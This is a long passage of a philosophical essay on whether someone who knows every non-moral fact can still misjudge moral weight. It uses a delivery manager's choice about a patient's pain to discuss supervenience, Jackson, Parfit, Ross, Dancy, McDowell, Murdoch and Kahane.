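But the comparison with gold is limited. Scientists discovered the number of protons in a gold atom by experiment, and a jeweller who doubts them can look at the evidence. Irene can't run an experiment to show Paul that wrongness is causing suffering for too little gain. Two people could agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about that, particularly about how much gain is too little.

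### Two identical deliveries

Philosophers who disagree about Moore's argument mostly agree that the non-moral facts fix the moral ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second embezzlement could not be right if it matched the first in how much he stole and how, the trust his customers had in him, what he did with the money, and all the consequences. This is supervenience, the claim that two situations alike in every non-moral fact must be alike morally. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the general idea in terms of copying, where duplicating the underlying facts also duplicates whatever supervenes on them.

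Suppose two depots have identical vans, patients and savings. If the van at one depot ought to leave tonight, the van at the other ought to leave too. A manager who says only one of them ought to leave, and insists that nothing else differs, has made a mistake. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought we might even suspect such a person of misusing the word "ought".

Supervenience does not imply that anyone who knew all the non-moral facts could work out the moral ones. It requires identical cases to have identical weights, but it leaves open what those weights are. Paul gives the pain 10 points at both depots and Irene gives it 90 at both, so they both respect supervenience. According to the encyclopedia, supervenience is even compatible with the principle that everyone ought always to do what I want.

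Simon Blackburn used this gap to argue against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitude to them. He held that it is a conceptual truth that acts alike in all natural respects are alike morally, but that no natural description of an act conceptually settles whether it is wrong. We can therefore conceive of one world in which waiting, on exactly the facts in the file, is wrong, and another in which it is permissible. But we can't conceive of a single world that contains both a wrong act of waiting and a permissible one just like it. If wrongness is a real property with no conceptual tie to particular natural facts, it is puzzling that we can't conceive of this mixture.

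Blackburn's explanation was that moral attitudes exist to guide decisions and would guide us badly if they varied between identical cases. Critics reply that guidance requires consistency only in situations people might actually face, whereas supervenience covers every possible situation. Realists answer that we may know from our concepts that the moral facts depend on the other facts in some fixed way, but not what that way is. This seems true of Paul and Irene, who agree that the pain has a correct weight given these facts but disagree about what it is.

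The connection between non-moral facts and what matters morally may also be too complicated for anyone to use. If the weight of pain varies with circumstances in endless ways, the only true rule linking non-moral facts to wrongness might be an infinitely long list of complete descriptions of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "monstrous entailment". The facts would then settle what matters, but no manager could learn the rule and apply it to a delivery.

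### Jackson's argument that the facts entail the morals

The philosopher Frank Jackson drew a much stronger conclusion from supervenience in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). As *Necessarily Coextensive Predicates and Reduction* explains, his argument has two stages. He first tries to show that moral properties are descriptive, meaning that we could pick them out in non-moral words. He then offers a method for finding out which descriptive properties they are.

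The first stage starts with a complete description, in non-moral words, of every possible wrong act, all joined by "or" into one enormous description. Every wrong act fits the enormous description because its own description is part of it. By supervenience, any act that fits must also be wrong, because it is exactly like some wrong act in every non-moral respect. "Wrong" and the enormous description therefore apply to the same acts in every possible world, and Jackson concludes that they stand for one property.

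The second stage is a theory about meaning. Jackson and Pettit, in *Moral Functionalism*, hold that moral terms get their meanings from their roles in folk morality, ordinary people's network of beliefs about right and wrong. They modelled this on a theory of mental words, on which "pain" means roughly whatever state is caused by injuries and makes people wince and seek relief. "Wrong" would likewise mean whatever property plays a certain role. For example, acts that hurt people for trivial gains usually have this property, and people who knowingly do such acts usually deserve blame. Ordinary moral beliefs contain mistakes and conflicts, so Jackson relies on mature folk morality, the version that would emerge from prolonged criticism and debate.

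Someone who had mastered the moral concepts and knew the complete descriptive truth could then check which property played each role and deduce what was right and wrong. The descriptive truth would entail the moral truth a priori, meaning that no further observation would be necessary. Jackson can also accept that Moore's question feels open. The jeweller's question about gold feels open until he learns enough about the material in his rings. Moral questions might feel open because the full analysis is extremely complicated and the debate that would complete it is unfinished.

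On this view, a person who knows the complete descriptive truth and still misjudges moral weight has reasoned badly or failed to master a moral concept. Either might be true of Paul. But the complete descriptive truth includes how people use moral words and what they would come to agree on after long debate, and the file on the delivery contains neither. Paul could know all about the van, the patient and the money, reason well, and still be unable to derive the right weights. Jackson's argument therefore applies more to an imaginary agent with unlimited knowledge than to a well-informed manager.

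The argument is vulnerable at both stages. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that a matching description for every moral term follows only from stronger and more doubtful forms of supervenience than the one Jackson cites. Many philosophers would also deny that two terms must refer to the same property if they always apply together. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, but these seem to be different properties.

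Williamson also objects to Jackson's assumption that exactly one set of properties fits the roles in folk morality. If those roles are loose enough to guarantee that something fits them, several different sets might. Mature folk morality might require that agony matter more than modest savings, yet be equally consistent with 75 points and with 90. The complete facts would then show that Paul's 10 points were wrong without showing that Irene's 90 were right.

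Different communities might also have different mature moralities. Suppose people elsewhere use "wrong" as we do, to criticise acts and guide conduct, but still give pain very little weight after all their debates. On Jackson's theory, their word seems to pick out a different property from ours, so if they said that waiting is not wrong and we said that it is, we would not be contradicting each other. Yet most people feel that this would be a real disagreement. Philosophers call this the Moral Twin Earth argument. Elliott and Isserow reply in *Moral Kombat* that disagreement between communities creates no special difficulty for views like Jackson's. Hatzimoysis argues in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* that the theory fails to reduce normativity, the "ought" in moral claims, to anything descriptive.

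It is also hard to say what mastering a moral concept involves. If Paul counts as having mastered "matters more" only when he gives pain roughly the right weight, he lacks the concept by definition, and the theory explains nothing about him. If he only has to use the words as other competent speakers do, he seems to have mastered it, since he can follow Irene's objections, answer them, and say what would change his mind.

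### Coherent people with strange priorities

Parfit noticed the same difficulty in theories of rationality. On what he calls the Deliberative Theory, people have most reason to do what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. Hume had written that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. If someone with a Doomsday Machine still had that preference after ideal deliberation, it would be rational, on this theory, for them to use the machine. Defenders of the theory can reply that nobody who was thinking clearly would have such a preference. But that reply is trivial if they define "thinking clearly" to exclude the preference, and it may be false if they are predicting what clear thinkers would want. Parfit preferred to say that some desires are irrational in themselves.

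Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar. Parfit calls him irrational, because agony is no more worth choosing for falling on a Tuesday.

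The man's mistake concerns his own pain, so it is a failure of prudence. Parfit's Within-a-Mile Altruist is closer to a moral case. He gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his home but does little for those a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational too, because it draws an arbitrary line. Yet Parfit says that having no concern for others at all, though deplorable, may not be irrational. If Paul undervalues every patient's pain equally, he draws no arbitrary line, so Parfit's charge of irrationality does not obviously apply to him.

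Sharon Street, a constructivist, denied that the Tuesday man must be irrational. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the two versions of the man that she considered. In one, his preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday. This fits Parfit's description, in which the man does care about his pain during Tuesday itself. In the other, he stays indifferent throughout Tuesday, like a monk who calmly endures hot coals. Street thought that this second man might not really suffer, and that his choice no longer looked so foolish.

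Chappell objects that the calm man's Tuesdays contain less suffering, so he may simply be avoiding suffering like everyone else. To remove this complication, he imagines the man choosing between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. The Tuesday session would make him suffer intensely and without detachment, perhaps by convincing him that it was Wednesday. The Wednesday session would make him suffer moderately. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he seems as irrational as before. That judgement rests on an intuition that Street's supporters need not share. But the example shows how easily a story about strange priorities can also include a difference in the facts. Similarly, Paul's 10 points would look more reasonable if the patient felt no distress at her pain.

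The ideally coherent Caligula is harder to explain away. Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor whose only aim is to make other people suffer, and whose beliefs and aims are all consistent. He has to understand suffering well to cause as much of it as possible. Paul gives the patient's pain too little weight, but this Caligula wrongly counts his victims' pain as a reason to cause it.

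Street accepts that such a person could exist. Constructivists like her believe that what we have reason to do depends on what follows from our own values and the non-moral facts, so on their view Caligula has most reason to keep torturing people. A reader's comment on a post by exapologist (2013) reports part of her reply to those who find this absurd, in which she seems to distinguish moral reasons from the reasons someone has overall. We could then say that Caligula's acts are morally wrong, even though he has no reason overall to stop.

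Other philosophers argue that Caligula could not be fully rational. Michael Smith starts from Bernard Williams's view, which he describes in *Ethics and the A Priori* as making a person's reasons depend on certain of their idealised desires. Williams thought that people who started with different desires could end up with different reasons. Smith argued that fully rational people would converge on the same desires, because rationality requires desires that can be justified as a coherent whole. But Caligula's desires already fit together perfectly, so Smith needs a further requirement of rationality that they fail to meet, and it can't just be a requirement to care about other people.

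Christine Korsgaard tried to find a contradiction in Caligula's position. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argued that anyone who acts for reasons must value his own humanity, meaning his capacity to choose ends and reflect on them. She also argued that reasons are essentially shareable, as the meanings of words are. On her view, Caligula therefore contradicts himself when he treats his own humanity as a source of reasons but denies that other people's humanity is one too. The disputed step is from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's. Caligula could reply that he values his own power of choice because it is his, and it is not obvious which rule of logic he would break.

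Realists can say that Caligula is coherent but mistaken. They think a set of values, like a set of beliefs about history, can be consistent and false. They then don't have to find a hidden contradiction in his values, but they do have to explain how the rest of us know that suffering counts against an act when Caligula, who reasons just as well, thinks the opposite. Street had raised a related problem in 2006, arguing that natural selection favoured whatever concerns helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those concerns also matched moral truths that hold independently of us. Realists have offered various replies, but they can't settle the matter just by pointing out that nearly everyone disagrees with Caligula.

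### What each view implies about Paul

On Hume's view, Paul's understanding could be perfect and the fault could lie in his feelings. Hume's modern followers can still call Paul mistaken. Gibbard treats moral judgements as expressing plans about how to live, and he thinks we can call someone else's plan sensible but incorrect. In *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, Kurth gives the example of a plan based on advice from someone the planner trusted but who turned out to be a bad adviser. If Paul took his 10 points from a finance director he trusted, Irene could call them an understandable mistake. Kurth adds that the philosopher Steve Daskal sees significant limits to the mistakes Gibbard can allow.

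Jackson would look for a slip in Paul's reasoning, a moral concept he has not mastered, or ignorance of where moral debate would lead. Smith and Korsgaard would look for a conflict among Paul's commitments. They would have a good chance of finding one, because Paul would probably want far more than 222 pounds to spend a night in severe pain himself. He might answer that his pain matters more because it is his, and they would have to show why that answer fails.

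Street could criticise Paul in much the same way, since he presumably loves some people and hates to see them suffer. But she could not if nothing he valued counted in favour of the patient. A realist would still call his 10 points wrong, while accepting that Paul might know every non-moral fact, reason without error, and never discover his mistake.

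## What judging moral weight consists in

If Paul knows every non-moral fact about the delivery and reasons without error, his mistake about the pain must lie in how he weighs it. Some philosophers describe weighing as a calculation, while others compare it to judging a poem or to seeing what is in front of one's eyes.

### Ross on conflicting duties

The Oxford philosopher Ross argued in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930) that most acts fall under several duties at once. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could help the victims of an accident instead. She has what Ross called prima facie duties both to keep the promise and to relieve distress. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as fulfilling a promise, that would make it a duty if nothing else about it mattered morally. Ross meant something real in the situation, which still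 counts when something else outweighs it. He apologised for the name because it suggests a first impression that may be false.

His list includes keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, doing good and not injuring others. Both delivery managers can appeal to it. Irene can point to the patient's distress and to the company's promise to supply her. Paul can reply that when he took the job, he promised to look after the company's money.

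Ross was as sure of the duties on his list as he was of arithmetic, but he had no such confidence about verdicts on particular acts. Keeping a promise doesn't by itself make an act right, since the act's other features may count against it, whereas a triangle with two equal sides always has two equal angles. He also thought no one could deduce the verdict from the duties, just as no one can deduce how good a poem is from a list of its beauties and faults. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* he allowed that some duties, such as keeping promises, are especially stringent, but he could find no general rules for comparing duties. For the rest, he quoted Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception."

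On this account, Paul can know all the facts, accept every duty on the list, make no logical error and still reach the wrong verdict. He has judged badly, much as a well-read person can misjudge a poem.

### Weighing with a scale

Classical utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, so they can put every consideration on one scale. Suppose the patient would lose 90 units of happiness over the night, and the 2,000 pounds would bring the company's shareholders 10. If Paul accepts the theory but gives the money 90 points, he has either got the amounts wrong or compared them incorrectly. The amounts are non-moral facts, so someone who knew them all would only have to do the arithmetic. If Paul rejects the theory, his mistake would instead be about what to measure.

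A scale probably does not remove the need for judgement altogether. Ross's main opponents, G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, thought the right act produces the most good, but they counted things besides pleasure as good. Someone still has to judge how much knowledge, say, is worth a given amount of pleasure.

Many utilitarians don't expect people to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right, from guides, which people follow when they decide. For example, investors succeed by buying low and selling high, but that is useless as advice. "Have a diversified portfolio" is a much better guide. A utilitarian manager might follow a rule of thumb against leaving patients in pain to save money. She would criticise Paul for using a bad rule, whether or not he had calculated anything.

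Ross thought utilitarians got promises wrong. Suppose keeping a promise would do one person 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do a stranger 1,001, with everything else equal. Utilitarians must recommend breaking it, but Ross thought only a much greater difference would justify this. Utilitarians replied that everything else is never equal, because keeping promises strengthens people's confidence in one another and breaking them weakens it. If the first effect adds 20 units of good and the second subtracts 30, keeping the promise produces 1,020 units and breaking it produces 971.

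Ross answered by raising the stranger's benefit, in this example to 1,051. Breaking the promise now produces 1,021, one unit more than keeping it, so the utilitarian has to recommend breaking it. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together. A promise between them could have no effect on general confidence, but he did not think this would cancel the duty to keep it.

Someone who keeps the promise when the totals are 1,020 and 1,021 has therefore made a small error on the utilitarian view and none on Ross's. Ross did not say how large the stranger's benefit would have to be before she ought to break the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes a case on the utilitarian side, from W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, in which a man promises to replace a string on a friend's violin, but the friend falls ill and can never play again. Ross said that both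 men would have understood the promise to lapse then. A utilitarian can say that they understood it this way because keeping it would do no good.

John Rawls objected more generally that rational discussion ends if we have no criteria for weighing principles against one another. He called a view like Ross's "half a conception". Rawls ranked his own principles of justice strictly, putting basic rights before the distribution of benefits. But under this ranking, a trivial infringement of someone's rights would be wrong even if it brought an enormous benefit to the worst off.

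Ross could also deny that discussion comes to an end. He thought people should test each moral conviction against others that stand up better to reflection. Irene can ask Paul what he thinks of a hospital that holds back morphine to save on overtime. If he condemns the hospital, he has to explain how that fits with his own view. If Paul approves of it, Ross could only ask him to think again, which is what Ross asked of readers who doubted that promises create moral claims.

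### Features that change sides

Ross assumed that a morally relevant feature always counts in the same direction, even when something else outweighs it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls this assumption atomism and defends holism, the view that the same feature can favour one act, have no bearing on a second and count against a third (quoted in PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*).

People's pleasure in what they do is a good example. A volunteer who enjoys reading to a blind neighbour seems to do something better than one who reads grudgingly, but a bully who enjoys frightening a child seems to do something worse than one who takes no pleasure in it. Suppose the reading is worth +30 and the frightening -30, and that pleasure adds 10 wherever it occurs. The cheerful volunteer scores 40, which seems fair. But the gleeful bully scores -20, which is better than the joyless bully's -30. To rank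 the bullies correctly, we have to subtract something for the pleasure.

A classical utilitarian would stand by the -20, since he thinks pleasure is good wherever it occurs. He could explain our disgust by the harm that people who enjoy cruelty tend to do later. But most people would probably think the bully's enjoyment made the act worse even if he never hurt anyone again.

In other cases, a reason disappears. Someone borrows a book from a colleague, which normally gives him a reason to return it to her. He then learns that she stole it from a library. In *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, Levine gives a borrowed item that proves to be stolen as one of Dancy's examples. An atomist might say that the borrower still has some reason to return the book to the thief, but a stronger reason to give it to the library. A holist can say that he no longer has any reason to return it to the thief. The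 holist's view seems right, because he would not owe the thief an apology for taking the book to the library, whereas the person who stops at the accident does owe her friend one.

Holism does not rule out adding weights. Once we know that the bully's pleasure counts as -10 here, we can add it to -30 and get -40. But we can't look up the usual weight of pleasure, or measure it in the volunteer's case and apply it to the bully's. We have to consider the features together to find out what each one weighs, and by then we have done most of the judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* therefore suggests that a perfect moral judge would need far more than a grasp of principles and the ability to apply them.

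Holism also adds to the facts an agent has to know. A borrower who gives the loan too much weight because he doesn't know the lender stole the book is only ignorant. A borrower who knows about the theft and still feels bound to return the book to the thief has misjudged the loan's moral weight.

Atomists can reply that holists have described the reasons carelessly. Perhaps the reason for returning the book was always that he had borrowed it from someone entitled to lend it. That reason always counts in favor of returning the book, and it was absent in the thief's case. But the description may need endless additions, since the rightful owner might have sold the book in the meantime or be planning to burn it.

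Garrett Cullity defends a weaker form of holism in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*. Some considerations can count for an act in one case and against it in another, he argues, while others always count in the same direction. The severe pain of an innocent patient is plausibly one of the latter. Its weight might still vary, but Paul would have to name some circumstance that makes this patient's pain matter less, and the file contains none.

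### Separating description from evaluation

So far, it has seemed that a person first learns what the features are and then weighs them. The philosopher John McDowell questioned whether we can always identify the features before evaluating them. He attacked the idea that a thick concept, such as "cruel", is a plain description with an evaluation attached. *From Thick to Thin* (Elstein and Hurka 2009) quotes his argument and then replies to it. The argument runs as follows when applied to cruelty.

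1. If "cruel" were a description plus a condemnation, the description alone would settle which acts are cruel.
2. Someone could then learn the description and predict which new acts people would call cruel, without making any sense of why they condemn them.
3. But to someone who makes no sense of the condemnation, cruel acts have no visible pattern in common.
4. Such a person could not predict the new cases, so "cruel" is not a description plus a condemnation.

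Most of the dispute concerns the pattern. Hilary Putnam gave two cases against the obvious candidate, pain. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without normally being cruel, and someone who debauches a young person to stop them from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. Supervenience guarantees that some enormous list of non-moral descriptions would cover every cruel act, but nobody could learn the word "cruel" from that list. Children do learn the word from a modest number of examples, which suggests that there is a pattern. McDowell could agree and say that they learn it by coming to see what people mind about those acts. Philosophers call the lack of an outwardly visible pattern "shapelessness", and Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, sets out to clarify the associated view that thick concepts are irreducibly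 thick.

If McDowell is right, anyone who fully grasps that an act is cruel seems to grasp something of how it matters. Factual understanding leaves out all moral words, so it would also leave out some morally relevant features. Paul could have memorized the file and still missed that waiting is callous.

But McDowell's own wording limits this conclusion. He thought someone could apply a community's word without sharing its admiration for the acts the word describes, but not without at least trying to make sense of that admiration. An anthropologist could understand why a community admires certain acts and predict its judgements very well without admiring the acts himself. Paul might understand Irene's horror of callousness in the same way and still give the pain 10 points. Showing that he must appreciate the pain himself would take a further argument.

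Elstein and Hurka accept that nobody can apply "cruel" or "courageous" without making some evaluations, but they deny that this makes the concepts indivisible. On their analysis, the evaluations inside a thick concept use only thin concepts, such as "good" and "bad", which evaluate an act without describing it. A courageous act involves accepting harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and is good for that reason. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilisation was worth more than their lives, whereas a man who dies rather than hand a robber a nickel is foolhardy. Cruelty involves causing something bad, either out of a desire for it or with indifference to it. On this account, the surgeons in Putnam's example were not cruel, because they neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it, while destroying a great talent can be cruel even if it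 doesn't hurt, because the loss is bad.

For other words, Elstein and Hurka leave part of the description open. Someone who calls a distribution "just" means that something about how it divides things among people makes it good, without specifying what. An egalitarian and someone who thinks people should get what they deserve can therefore disagree about justice while using the same concept.

Some thick concepts involve ratios like the ones Irene and Paul disagree about. According to Elstein and Hurka, parents are nepotistic when they prefer their children's happiness to strangers' more strongly than its value, from the parent's point of view, makes appropriate. Suppose a father cares 20 times as much about his daughter's happiness as about a stranger's. Someone who thinks the right ratio is 10 to 1 will call him nepotistic, and someone who thinks it is 30 to 1 will not, though both know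 exactly how he feels. Irene and Paul may disagree in the same way about whether waiting is callous, because they already disagree about how bad the pain is.

A defender of McDowell could reverse this order and say that we learn which goals are good by first judging which acts are courageous or kind. Elstein and Hurka find this implausible because they think the value of saving Greece explains why the Spartans were courageous, not the other way round. They seem to have shown that McDowell's argument about applying words to new cases is not enough to establish that some concepts are irreducibly thick, though they do not claim to have refuted every argument for that view.

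In his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016), Pekka Väyrynen asks how thick concepts combine description with evaluation, and whether the evaluation is inherent in them at all. He thinks it is not part of the word's meaning, and that speakers convey it by using the word, much as people convey many other things they don't actually say. Someone who sees nothing wrong with open sexual display will avoid calling a dance "lewd". But she may also be reluctant to say that it is not lewd, because that suggests there would be something wrong with a lewd dance. If condemnation were simply part of the word's meaning, she should be able to reject it easily by denying that the dance was lewd.

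On Väyrynen's view, Paul could agree that waiting is callous, understand the word as well as Irene does, and still think that callousness matters little in business. This would sound odd, but he would not have misunderstood the word. Väyrynen can also accept that cruel acts have no pattern visible to an outsider. Chairs have no common shape or material either, and that doesn't make calling something a chair a form of praise.

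### Considerations that fall silent

McDowell also doubted that a virtuous person decides by weighing. In his view, once she sees what the situation requires, the opposing considerations are silenced, meaning they stop being reasons there, although they might be good reasons elsewhere. For an honest cashier alone with the till, the 50 pounds she could take is no reason to steal, so she does not weigh it against the wrongness of stealing.

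Irene differs from this cashier because she gave the saving 10 points, and a large enough saving would lead her to keep the van back. If the pain had silenced the saving for her, she would have given it 0, and no increase in the amount would have changed her mind.

McDowell drew on Aristotle's contrast between a virtuous person and a merely self-controlled one, who acts rightly but has to overcome a temptation. He thought the self-controlled person does not see the situation quite as the virtuous person does, because desire clouds his view. On this account, the weak-willed manager, who gives the pain 90 points but keeps the van back, would not fully appreciate the pain either. Anyone who did understand it in McDowell's demanding sense could not misjudge its weight. Misweighting is then a failure to understand, but only because McDowell's sense of understanding includes much more than knowing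 the non-moral facts.

Silencing describes the cashier well but many harder choices poorly. Ross thought that someone who breaks a promise to relieve distress still recognises a duty to keep it. Courage is also a difficult case for McDowell. On Elstein and Hurka's account, the danger has to count against the act, or nothing would distinguish the Spartans from the man who dies for a nickel. McDowell could reply that the danger counts while a soldier is working out what courage requires, and is silenced once he knows. He could add that the soldier may still value his life and regret losing it. But then it is hard to tell, in any single case, whether the soldier's reasons for staying alive have been silenced or only heavily outweighed.

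### Murdoch's mother-in-law

Iris Murdoch described a change of mind that doesn't look much like weighing. Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* reprints her example from *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A woman, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, brusque and "always tiresomely juvenile", but she hides this and behaves beautifully to her. Murdoch supposes that D then emigrates or dies, so that M's outward behaviour can't change. M reflects that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple and delightfully youthful.

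M seems to have learned nothing new about D, since she has only her memories to go on. She changed her mind about what D's qualities were, rather than starting with a settled list and revising how each one counted. So it isn't enough to say that D's bluntness used to count against D and now counts in her favour, as pleasure counts against the bully and in favour of the volunteer. "Juvenile" and "youthful" are thick words for much the same behaviour, so McDowell could say that M has noticed a feature of D that she had missed. Elstein and Hurka could say that M now thinks better of the behaviour and has chosen her words to match.

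M may have learned some ordinary facts as well. Jealous people remember selectively, and when M looks again she might recall that D was brusque only with guests who had condescended to D. M also learns that she is jealous, which gives her reason to distrust her old opinion but doesn't settle what she should think instead.

Murdoch called what M does attention, by which she meant looking at someone justly and lovingly. She accepted that some people would say M was deluding herself, and a mother who wanted to think well of her son's marriage could easily delude herself. M's new view is more credible if it explains memories that the old one left out, and if she would still hold it after a visit from D.

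Paul could attend better without leaving his desk, by rereading the line about severe pain and thinking through the hours between midnight and the van's arrival. He might then give the pain 60 points, though the file would contain nothing new. He would have learned a fact only if what such a night is like is itself a fact, and one he had lacked.

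## Can someone who has never suffered know how bad suffering is?

Philosophers who ask what someone who has never suffered would fail to know often start from Mary, a scientist in a 1982 thought experiment by Frank Jackson. She has always lived in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a red rose, she seems to learn something new, which is what it is like to see red. Jackson meant the story to refute physicalism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* defines as the doctrine that the world is entirely physical. If Mary knew all the physical facts and still had a fact to learn, then some facts are not physical.

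Guy Kahane makes a parallel argument about pain in *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2009). He argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, which is knowledge of what is good or bad, or of what there is reason to do. Suppose the delivery company hires a third manager, Nora, who has never felt pain but has learned everything scientists know about it. She can trace the nerves involved, predict what patients will say, and quote the prices people pay for relief. On his account, she still gains new normative knowledge when she traps her hand in a van door on her first day.

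Before her accident, Nora might have been able to give the patient's night of pain the right number of points without being able to appreciate how much it mattered, because she could have got the number from Irene.

### What a first pain might teach

One way to set out the argument is as follows.

1. Before the accident, Nora knows every physical fact about pain.
2. When the door closes on her hand, she learns something about how bad pain is.
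3. What she learns is a new fact, not just a new way of thinking about an old one.
4. Some facts about how bad pain is therefore go beyond the physical facts.

Kahane argues against internalists about practical reason, who hold, as Bernard Williams did, that a person's reasons depend on her own desires. (Motivational internalism is a different view.) An internalist would say Nora has a reason to avoid pain because she wants to avoid it, or would want to if she felt it. But she could have worked out from her books that she would want it to stop. If her reason consisted only in that desire, the accident would teach her nothing about her reasons. Yet it seems to teach her that the pain is bad, and that she wants it to stop because it is bad. Kahane thinks constructivists, such as Sharon Street, face a similar difficulty.

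Many physicalists would reject the third premise. In *Notes to Qualia*, Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019) discuss what they call the New Knowledge/Old Fact View, on which Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. She gains a phenomenal concept of red, a way of thinking about the experience that people normally get by having it. She is then like the jeweller who learns about gold's protons. Similarly, Nora might already have known that severe pain is very bad, and now know it in a new way, by attending to her hand and thinking "*this* is very bad". If so, she could have given the patient's pain 90 points before the accident, which improved only her appreciation of how bad the pain is.

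How well this reply works depends on what Nora had read. If she had read some moral philosophy, she probably already believed that pain was bad. If she had read only science, she may never have considered whether pain was bad, and the idea would be new to her under any description. Even in that case, she might have reached a conclusion her books already supported.

Jackson later stopped taking Mary's apparent discovery at face value. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he suggests that she seems to learn something extra because she acquires certain information in a very unusual way. Someone who lands in Chicago and wants to know whether the weather is typical for the time of year normally has to collect a lot of information. Mary gets comparably complicated information just by looking. Nora had pieced together from hundreds of reports how pain drives out every other thought. She may likewise learn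 this in a second from the pain in her hand, and it would feel like a discovery even if she had known it for years.

Another objection to the second premise is that Nora may learn a new fact, but one about psychology. She already knew that people avoid pain, and now she knows what about it makes them do so. She then infers that pain is bad, much as she might infer from other evidence that something is harmful. If so, Nora did not know every relevant non-moral fact before the accident, and if she had given the pain only 10 points, ignorance could explain her mistake.

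Even if Kahane is right, Nora has learned only about her own pain. She still has to conclude that the patient's pain counts against keeping the van in the depot, and the pain in her hand doesn't show her that. The ideally coherent Caligula has presumably felt plenty of pain and still tortures people. Experience may be necessary for appreciating how bad suffering is, but it isn't enough to make someone give other people's suffering the right weight.

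### People who feel no pain, and people who don't mind it

Nora is imaginary, but some people are born unable to feel pain. Children with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare and usually genetic condition, may bite through their tongues or walk on broken bones without noticing.

In 2006 the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared about a dozen people born unable to feel physical pain with people who feel it normally. The two groups gave similar ratings to painful situations described in words, and were about equally ready to see pain in photographs or films of faces. But when they watched videos of accidents in which nobody grimaced or cried out, the people who had never felt such pain gave lower and more variable ratings and were less upset. Only in that group did people with more emotional empathy tend to give higher ratings.

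They seem to have learned roughly how much various injuries hurt from what other people say and do, and to have made mistakes mainly when they had no such cues. So experience probably helps people judge how severe a pain is, especially in unfamiliar cases, but they can often judge it without that experience. A manager with this condition who read "severe pain" in the file could rely on those words, and might well agree with Irene.

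This was one small study, though, and the participants rated how much an injury would hurt, not how much it matters morally. Unlike Nora, people with congenital insensitivity know what it is to suffer, because they can be lonely, frightened or bereaved, and they may draw on that when they think about other people's pain.

People with pain asymbolia say that a pinprick hurts and can describe the pain, but they don't pull away, and some smile. In 1988 the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients, all with damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain. Other patients have become indifferent to pain in other ways. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Pain for Ethicists* mentions numerous published cases of people who report pain but do not find it unpleasant. In 1948, for example, C. D. Hawkes and Nicholas Gotten reported on ten dying patients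 whose surgeons had cut connections in the frontal lobes to relieve their pain. The patients said they noticed some pain when they thought about it, but they were indifferent to it.

If we take these reports at face value, a person can have the sensation of pain without the part that makes it awful. In *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, Mitchell imagines a torturer drilling into his tooth. The drilling damages the tooth and frightens him, and the unpleasant pain is arguably also bad for him in itself. An asymbolic patient in the same chair would have the damaged tooth without that further harm. If Nora's first pain had been asymbolic, it would probably have taught her very little about why the patient needs her painkillers.

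Some philosophers infer that pain is bad only because people dislike it. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that this doesn't follow. Even if people could feel a pain without disliking it, and that pain were not bad in itself, ordinary pain might still be bad because of what it feels like. Patients with pain asymbolia might not have that feeling, even though they call what they feel "pain".

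It is hard to be sure what people with asymbolia feel. Doctors have described few clear cases, and they have to rely on what patients with brain damage say about their own experience. Berthier's patients also tended not to react to threats, so the philosopher Colin Klein thinks asymbolic patients have stopped caring about their bodies rather than lost one component of pain. Most of these patients had also felt ordinary pain for decades before their brain damage, and they may remember it. The reports mainly describe how the patients react to their own pain, so we can't tell from them whether an asymbolic manager would give someone else's pain too few points.

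### Taking someone's word for it

Before her accident, Nora could have asked Irene how much the pain mattered and believed the answer. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but has begun to realise that eating it raises moral issues. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she accepts this without further thought. Hills would say that Eleanor may know that it is wrong but does not understand why. If she understood why, she could follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, and work out the answer in similar cases.

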